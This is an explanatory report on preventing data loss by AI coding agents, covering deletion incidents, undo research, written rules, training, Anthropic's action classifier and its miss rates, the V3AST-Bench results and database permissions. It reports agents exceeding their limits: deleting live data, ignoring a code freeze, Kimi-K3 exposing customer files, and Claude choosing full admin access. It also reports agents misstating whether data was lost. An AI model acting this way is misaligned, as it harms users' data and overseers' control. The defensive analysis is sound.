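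The Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 after the finished edit disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. But an agent may not have been involved. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI, then denied that an agent had acted independently, and finally blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

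Regardless of who deleted the edit, TV4's programme director said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the season can still air. But original material only lets people redo lost work, not recover it, and Aftonbladet's source put the loss at several hundred days of work.

### When an agent reports that data is safe or lost

An agent can wrongly say that data is lost or that it is safe, because it relies on whatever output it has seen. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his database was beyond recovery, but a rollback restored it. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported that the editor had wiped all his uncommitted changes. A Cursor employee replied that this looked like a bug and that the work should still be in Git's stash.

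When an agent says that data is safe, it should give the backup's location, date and size, and say whether anyone has restored it, because "backup completed" may mean only that a program finished.

Claude reported the loss to Baude fairly well. It named the deleted files and said it hadn't restored them. According to Tom's Hardware, it also asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox or whether it should try from the browser. Leaving that choice to him was sensible, because a hurried repair can destroy what is left. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. After an unexpected deletion, an agent should stop changing the system, list the copies that might exist and let a person decide how to recover the files.

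### Research on undo for agents

When agents were still rare, *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting users undo an agent's actions instead of constantly approving them, an approach it called "post-facto LLM validation". The user checks what an action did after it has run and reverses it if necessary. Until then, limits on what the agent can access confine the damage. People often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command, but some results can't be reversed.

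Later systems mostly try to delay when an action takes effect. They borrow from databases the idea of a transaction, a group of steps that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (2026) stages the agent's effects and then either commits or abandons them. In 15 trials with files, its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a private copy of the project, where it can edit, take snapshots and roll back freely. The agent needs approval only to move its work into the real project.

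Saving an agent's state as well as its files takes longer. *RippleCP* (2026) measured an average of 4.38 seconds to create a checkpoint and 9.69 seconds to restore one, with an average size of about 14 MB. An agent that saved a checkpoint before each of 200 commands would spend nearly 15 minutes saving them and use about 2.8 GB of storage. These checkpoints also leave out running programs, so a test server the agent was using may be gone after a restore. Cordon's much smaller figure isn't directly comparable because it covers only the reversal of file changes.

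Neither approach can undo an action already completed on another company's system. For that, researchers use compensation, which database specialists developed in the 1980s for jobs too long to run as one transaction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the method, known as a saga, in which a program divides the job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that reverses its effects. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the reversing operations for the third, second and first. RAC applies this to agents by finding the right reversing operation for each tool the agent used and the details that operation needs, such as the number of the booking to cancel.

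*POLAR* (2026) describes two related systems. SagaLLM has a language model write the reversing steps when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs live systems, keeps a stack of its agents' actions, and an "undo agent" reverses them if a measure of the system's health gets worse. *POLAR* criticizes such systems because people can inspect the recovery path only after the action has run. A person deciding whether to approve a deletion needs to see that path beforehand, which is the reason to write the recovery steps before making the change.

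Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent raises a price from $20 to $25 and a second adds 10%, making it $27.50. If the first agent undoes its change by setting the price back to $20, it also erases the second agent's increase. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats coordinating compensation between agents as an open problem. It also proposes that any rule permitting an action with outside effects specify how to compensate for that action.

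Restoring the agent itself is also dangerous because it loses its memory of what it did after the checkpoint. For example, if an agent refunds a customer $40, crashes, and is restored to a point before the refund, it has no record of the refund and pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. It describes ACRFence, a prototype that logs irreversible effects and checks the log on every restoration. The log must survive the rollback, and someone must have already marked the effect as irreversible.

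Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also restore an approval it has already used. If the developer allowed one deletion and the agent carried it out, the restored copy may treat that permission as unused. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) studied existing checkpoint systems and found five recurring kinds of failure, including some involving outside effects. It concludes that a technically correct restoration doesn't guarantee a secure one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a sound snapshot may contain a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. After any restoration, the agent should therefore check the outside world again and ask for fresh approval.

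Most of this work consists of prototypes, and the field is small. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Does easy undo invite carelessness?

One objection to rollback is that developers and agents have little reason to avoid mistakes they can easily undo. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lends this some support by promising users that "you never have to worry about losing your work". But a default rollback leaves the database unchanged, and recovering a production database requires a separate procedure. A user who takes the promise literally may approve a change to customer data that she would otherwise have refused.

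There seems to be little direct evidence on whether undo makes people or agents more reckless, but some extra boldness would be reasonable. An agent that can reverse an edit in a second should try things without interrupting anyone. Withholding undo to keep people careful would do more harm than good, since people miss many dangerous commands anyway.

The main risk is that a developer who has rewound fifty edits without trouble may expect the next rewind to restore a deleted table. Tools can make the limit visible by showing before each action whether their undo covers it, and by not labeling a restore as full when it skipped files or left a database unchanged. Aegis OS helps for the same reason. The agent works in a private copy, where its mistakes don't affect other people, and approval comes at the point where they would.

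A rollback can itself destroy work. Google calls rewinding a destructive action, and GitHub warned in May 2026 that users could not reverse a rewind in its command-line tool. An agent should therefore save the broken state before rolling back. That state may contain hours of someone's good work, and it is often the best evidence of what went wrong.

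## Written rules, training and enforced limits

An agent can ignore the five practices even when its team knows them. There are four ways to make an agent follow a practice. The team can write a rule into the agent's instructions. The model's developer can train the habit into the model. The harness can check each action before it runs. Someone can also set a limit the agent can't change, such as a database account that isn't allowed to delete anything.

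The table takes one rule, "do not delete live data", through all four.

| Way of securing it | What it looks like | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A sentence in the instructions the agent reads at the start | The agent loses track of the sentence, or thinks the live database is a test copy |
| Trained habit | A model that tends to leave other people's data alone | The situation differs from the training, or the next model has a weaker habit |
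| Check on each action | A classifier that reads every command before it runs | The classifier mistakes a vague remark for permission, or can't tell which database the command would reach |
| Enforced limit | A database account that can read orders but not delete them | The agent finds a stronger account, or destroys the data in a way the limit doesn't cover |

Written rules and trained habits both work through the model's choices, so neither helps when the model has its facts wrong. The agent that emptied a website's live database through Prisma in July 2026 may not have broken any rule it knew of, because the command looked like a harmless comparison. An account without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion. A check doesn't rely on the agent's beliefs, but it usually relies on another model's judgement. An enforced limit works the same way regardless of what any model believes,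 but it can't adjust to what the user wants.

### What a written rule can secure

OpenDev is an open-source coding agent that runs in the terminal. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, prints the instructions it gives the model. Those on action safety begin: "Carefully consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions." The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but it has to ask before three kinds of action:

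- destructive ones, such as deleting branches or dropping database tables
- ones that are hard to reverse, such as a force-push or `git reset --hard`
- ones that other people will see, such as pushing code, sending messages or changing shared permissions

The instructions also cover some of the judgements that agents in earlier examples got wrong. Approval for one action doesn't extend to similar actions elsewhere. The agent shouldn't take a destructive shortcut to get around an obstacle. If it finds files it doesn't recognise, it should investigate before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work.

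No permission system could express that last rule, since a computer has no record of which files somebody still cares about. A team can also add a written rule in a minute, explain the reason for it and use it with any model. Written rules are the only way to tell an agent local facts, such as that the "test" database also holds the finance team's figures.

A rule in the instructions is only part of the text the model reads, and its influence can fade. In Bui's example, an agent told to run the tests after every edit does so for the first few turns, but after 20 tool calls it stops without reporting it, although the instruction is still there. Bui saw such lapses consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, and attributes them to the model's attention shifting towards recent messages. This is one developer's experience with one system, and newer models may follow instructions for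 longer. Still, a clean-up often comes at the end of a long job, when a rule given at the start has had the most time to lose its influence.

OpenDev repeats an instruction just before the model needs it. The harness detects eight situations, such as an agent declaring itself finished while items remain on its list, and inserts a short reminder. Reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as additions to the standing instructions. OpenDev limits how often most of them can appear, because a model starts to ignore a reminder that appears every turn. Most of the eight situations concern finishing the work, and none involves an imminent deletion. A team could add a reminder that repeats the rule about live data whenever the agent proposes a command that deletes something.

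Other instructions can also weaken a rule. OpenDev lets its agent skip confirmation if the user explicitly asks it to work more autonomously, though the agent should still consider the risks. A developer who types "stop asking and get it done" probably means file edits, but the agent could interpret this as permission to drop database tables too.

An agent may break a rule even when it has read the rule recently and the rule has no exceptions. Jason Lemkin's code freeze did not stop Replit's agent, and in SABER, warnings inside the project did little to restrain the models. Written rules are a good way to inform a cooperative agent, but they are weak protection for irreplaceable data.

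### What OpenAI trained its models to do

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. For example, if the agent changes a line in the delivery-date function and the developer then changes the same line, the agent may restore its own version and erase hers.

According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model not to revert a user's edits through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good behaviour. A simulated user made conflicting edits during the tasks, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI repeated the training for the next two Codex models, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

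To measure the effect, OpenAI introduced a test of whether a user's changes survive the task, the same test it later ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, gives second-hand scores that rise from 66% to 76% to 88%. The 66% is probably for GPT-5-Codex, which came out before OpenAI described this training, and the 88% is for GPT-5.3-Codex. thezvi points out that GPT-5.3-Codex still failed 12% of test cases.

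Training may not account for the whole increase. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. If the test included those instructions, part of the last jump came from a written rule.

Later results do not show a steady rise. *GPT-5.5* (bayesiansapien, 2026) reports a score of 0.90 for GPT-5.5, up from 0.86. OpenAI's later comparison put GPT-5.5 at 0.88 and Sol at 0.83. The two GPT-5.5 scores may differ because OpenAI retests recent versions of its older models, as the GPT-5.6 card explains. On these numbers, most of the improvement came by February 2026. A team that relies on a trained habit therefore has to test it again whenever the model changes.

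The score is also narrower than its name, "destructive action avoidance", suggests. OpenAI's examples of the danger are commands that delete files or overwrite a repository's history, and the training rewarded models for keeping a user's edits. Neither is much evidence of how a model would treat a live database. A model that is careful with other people's files can also still delete them if it mistakes them for its own, as Sol did in July 2026 when it confused a temporary folder with the user's home folder.

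Rewarding a model for never reverting changes could also teach it to leave its own mistakes in place. A second measure, "perfect reversion", therefore tracks whether the model undoes its own changes without damaging the user's. According to bayesiansapien, that score rose from 0.18 to 0.52 with GPT-5.5. This is a large gain, but the model still reverts cleanly only about half the time in such tests, so it can't replace a commit made before the work begins.

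### How auto mode checks an action

A check can stop a bad action after the model has decided to take it. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. The harness allows file reads and edits inside the project and sends most other actions, including shell commands, to the action classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier" might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't normally receive the output of commands or the contents of files the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

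If a classifier can't see what the agent has read, and the agent wants to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. If it hasn't seen the settings file, it also may not know that `python manage.py flush --no-input` would empty the live database.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and this second decision is final.

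When a command is refused, the agent receives the reason in place of the command's output, along with an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. The agent can then carry on, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If a script started the run and nobody can answer, the harness ends the process.

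Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by employees) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block 85, and the two stages together would block 4. However, the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

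Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones. The first stage alone would stop about nine of the overeager actions and block 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight and block 40. Using only the first stage would therefore catch about one more dangerous action but block 810 more harmless ones, and users who met that many refusals would probably turn the check off. These estimates rest on a small sample of overeager actions, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

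The trade-off is different for live systems, because the agent takes few actions there and a mistake does far more damage. A team building its own harness could have a person review every production command that the first stage flags, and use the second stage only for everything else.

Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to stop it from inferring more consent than users' remarks conveyed, but found no change that did more good than harm.

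### What Anthropic changed later

Unlike a list of forbidden commands, the classifier can use facts about the systems it protects, and by August 2026 Anthropic had given it more of them. The classifier now receives the output of `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

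Anthropic also introduced "hard denies", which are kinds of action that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has said. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is one by default. A company could add deleting from its production database, which would remove the problem of vague consent. But the classifier still has to recognise that a command is forbidden, so a hard deny is less certain to prevent a deletion than an account without permission to delete.

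Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. The 12% and 7% figures are not estimates of the miss rate in normal work, because the attacks were deliberately malicious.

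Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from actual use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison favours auto mode, as did the experiment with 1,053 testers. But users chose their own mode in these sessions, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the sample contains only flagged sessions.

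Anthropic also describes a case inside the company in which the classifier flagged Claude's commands before they ran. During a long session, Claude had tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. At launch, it said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The advice fits the error rates, because a 17% miss rate is much better than no check but too high for a database that a company can't replace.

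### How agents behave without checks or limits

In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. They turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox, but ran everything inside disposable containers. The results therefore show how much the models' training and the harnesses' instructions protect a system without other safeguards.

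The benchmark has 212 tasks, each containing a danger such as a request or a planted instruction that would lead to harm. One of its nine risk types, destructive operations, covers deleting or overwriting data that existed before the task began, but not removing temporary files the agent has just created. After each run, a program inspects the files, databases and logs to see whether the harm occurred, so the verdict doesn't depend on a language model or the agent's report.

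Every task also has a harmless version that requires similar work. Each combination made four attempts at each version of every task. Feng and colleagues counted a task only if the agent completed the harmless version all four times, which keeps a weak agent from looking safe just because it failed before it could do damage. They recorded harm if it occurred in any of the four risky runs.

| Model and harness | Twins completed | Tasks with harm |
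|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 92.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Pi | 95.8% | 18.7% |
| GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.3 in Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |

Newer models had improved most on two types of risk, destructive operations and running untrusted code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a deletion presents the model with a clear decision about what could be lost. Agents had most trouble with unsafe dependencies, where the dangerous choice looks like ordinary engineering. The paper shows each model's results on destructive operations only in a chart, so the percentages in the table cover all nine risks. Deletions may account for a smaller share of the harm than those totals suggest.

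The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 indicates that training can help a great deal, since both completed the same share of twins. But a trained habit doesn't work every time. Across four harnesses, Opus 4.8 had 769 combinations of task and harness that counted. It caused harm in none of the four runs for 574 of them, in every run for 103, and in only some runs for the other 92. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well next time.

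The two GLM-5.3 rows show that the harness mattered too. Codex's instructions tell the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, whereas Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out asking. It then made the change and published it. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. A team that adds a rule about caution should therefore also check its harness's instructions about persistence.

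These figures don't show how the companies' products compare in normal use, because the researchers switched off the products' main safeguards and put a danger in every task. Sol also worked at low reasoning effort in Codex, while the Claude models worked at high effort in Claude Code. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### Setting a limit that holds

An enforced limit on a database can be very short. In PostgreSQL, this line lets an account named `agent` read orders and add new ones:

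```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON orders TO agent;
```

If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete orders, the database rejects any attempt to delete one, whether the agent is mistaken, exceeding its task or following an attacker's instructions. The command still fails after 200 tool calls, regardless of what the conversation says.

The limit protects the data only if it covers every way of destroying it. Suppose the agent also needs to correct delivery dates, and the team gives it the right to update the whole table. The agent still can't delete an order, but it can blank out every customer's address. Permission to update only the `delivery_date` column would prevent that. The account also mustn't own the table, because an owner can drop it or restore its own permissions. And the limit applies only to that account, so it fails if the agent finds an administrator's password. PocketOS's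 agent found a similar credential, a token with full power over the company's hosting account.

Harnesses can enforce limits as well. In OpenDev, a team can write a script that examines each action before it runs. If the script returns a particular code, the harness blocks the action, and neither the model nor an approval setting can override the block. The script can also alter a command, for example by adding `--dry-run`. Like any list of dangerous commands, the script catches only what its author thought to look for. It also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

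Bui prefers not to give the model dangerous tools at all. In OpenDev's planning mode, the model's tools are all read-only. Bui argues that a model may generate reasons to use a forbidden tool if it is available, but can't call a tool that isn't there. This approach works well for planning but less well for an agent with a shell, because that single tool can do almost anything the account allows.

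Agents can also mistake their own precautions for real limits. In a V3AST-Bench task, an agent suspected that a program was harmful and tested it on copied files in a temporary folder that it called a "sandbox". Using copies did not restrict where the program could write, and the program left ten junk files in the real project. In a similar run, Qwen3.8-Max first restricted the program's view of the file system, and the junk files stayed inside the test area. A team should test its own limits too, for example by logging in as the agent and trying to delete a made-up order from a copy of the database with the same permissions.

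### Whether only enforced limits count

Some developers conclude that rules, training and classifiers are distractions because each works most of the time but not always. Vaughan treats the July deletions as proof that the sandbox was always necessary. Bui argues that the main defence should be to make violations structurally impossible, because this is more robust than checking permissions while the agent runs.

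Arithmetic supports this view when a loss would be permanent. Suppose a model proposes to destroy live data in one task out of 1,000, and a classifier misses 17% of those proposals. About one task in 5,900 would then end in a loss, so a team that gives its agents 500 tasks a week would lose data roughly every 12 weeks. The starting rate is invented, but even at a tenth of that rate, the team would expect a loss about every two years. Setting permissions correctly reduces the risk far more than further improving the classifier would.

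Enforced limits can't express every intention. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase her account, which means deleting live data and may be a legal duty. A database can allow or forbid deletions from the customer table, but it can't check which customer made the request. An agent therefore can't do the job without a permission that would also let it delete the wrong account. Similarly, a sandbox that lets the agent edit a project can't distinguish a useful edit from one that wipes out an afternoon of the developer's work.

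A narrower tool can partly solve this problem. The shop could give the agent a command that takes the number of an erasure request, closes only the account named in it and waits 30 days before removing the data. The limit would then match the intention much more closely. But somebody has to write and maintain each such tool, so this makes sense for common or dangerous operations but not for every task. For the rest, the team still depends on the agent understanding what the user meant.

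People also set limits badly. PocketOS's token was far too broad, and Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for its disputed outage. Agents make the same mistake. In a case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier flagged the mismatch, which prevented the faulty limit. Limits that are too tight can also lead developers to give agents full access.

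The claim that only enforced limits count holds for permanent losses that the team can describe without referring to anyone's intentions, such as an agent dropping the orders table. The team should enforce limits against these losses and treat the other layers as extra protection. Where the right action depends on what somebody wanted, the team has to rely mainly on rules, training and checks, and it needs a way to recover when they fail.

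### Matching the method to the practice

The table applies this reasoning to the five practices. It is a synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard.

| Practice | What to enforce | What to leave to rules, training or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging risky operations | A prompt before named operations, such as deleting shared data | Recognising risks that nobody listed, and explaining them clearly |
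| Using commands that work in a sandbox | The boundary itself | Writing commands that fit inside it, and asking for narrow access when they can't |
| Separating infrastructure changes | Separate credentials for production, and deletion protection | Placing each change in the right tier |
| Keeping changes reviewable | A colleague's approval before code enters the main version | Giving each change one purpose, and describing honestly what the agent tested |
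| Preparing rollback | Scheduled backups that the agent can't delete | Choosing the right recovery method, and deciding when to use it |

Reviewability is the hardest of the five to enforce. Services such as GitHub can block a change until a colleague approves it, but they can't ensure that the colleague has read it. A harness could also reject any pull request over 500 lines, but an agent might then split a refactor into three arbitrary pieces, each harder to understand than the whole. Giving each change one purpose takes judgement, so that instruction belongs in the written rules, and a reviewing model can check whether the agent has followed it.

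Rollback is easier to divide between enforced limits and judgment. A harness can block a migration on a live database until it finds a backup from the last hour, and it can check the backup's date and size without using a model. It can't determine whether restoring that backup would be the right response to a particular fault, for example if customers have placed orders since the backup was made.
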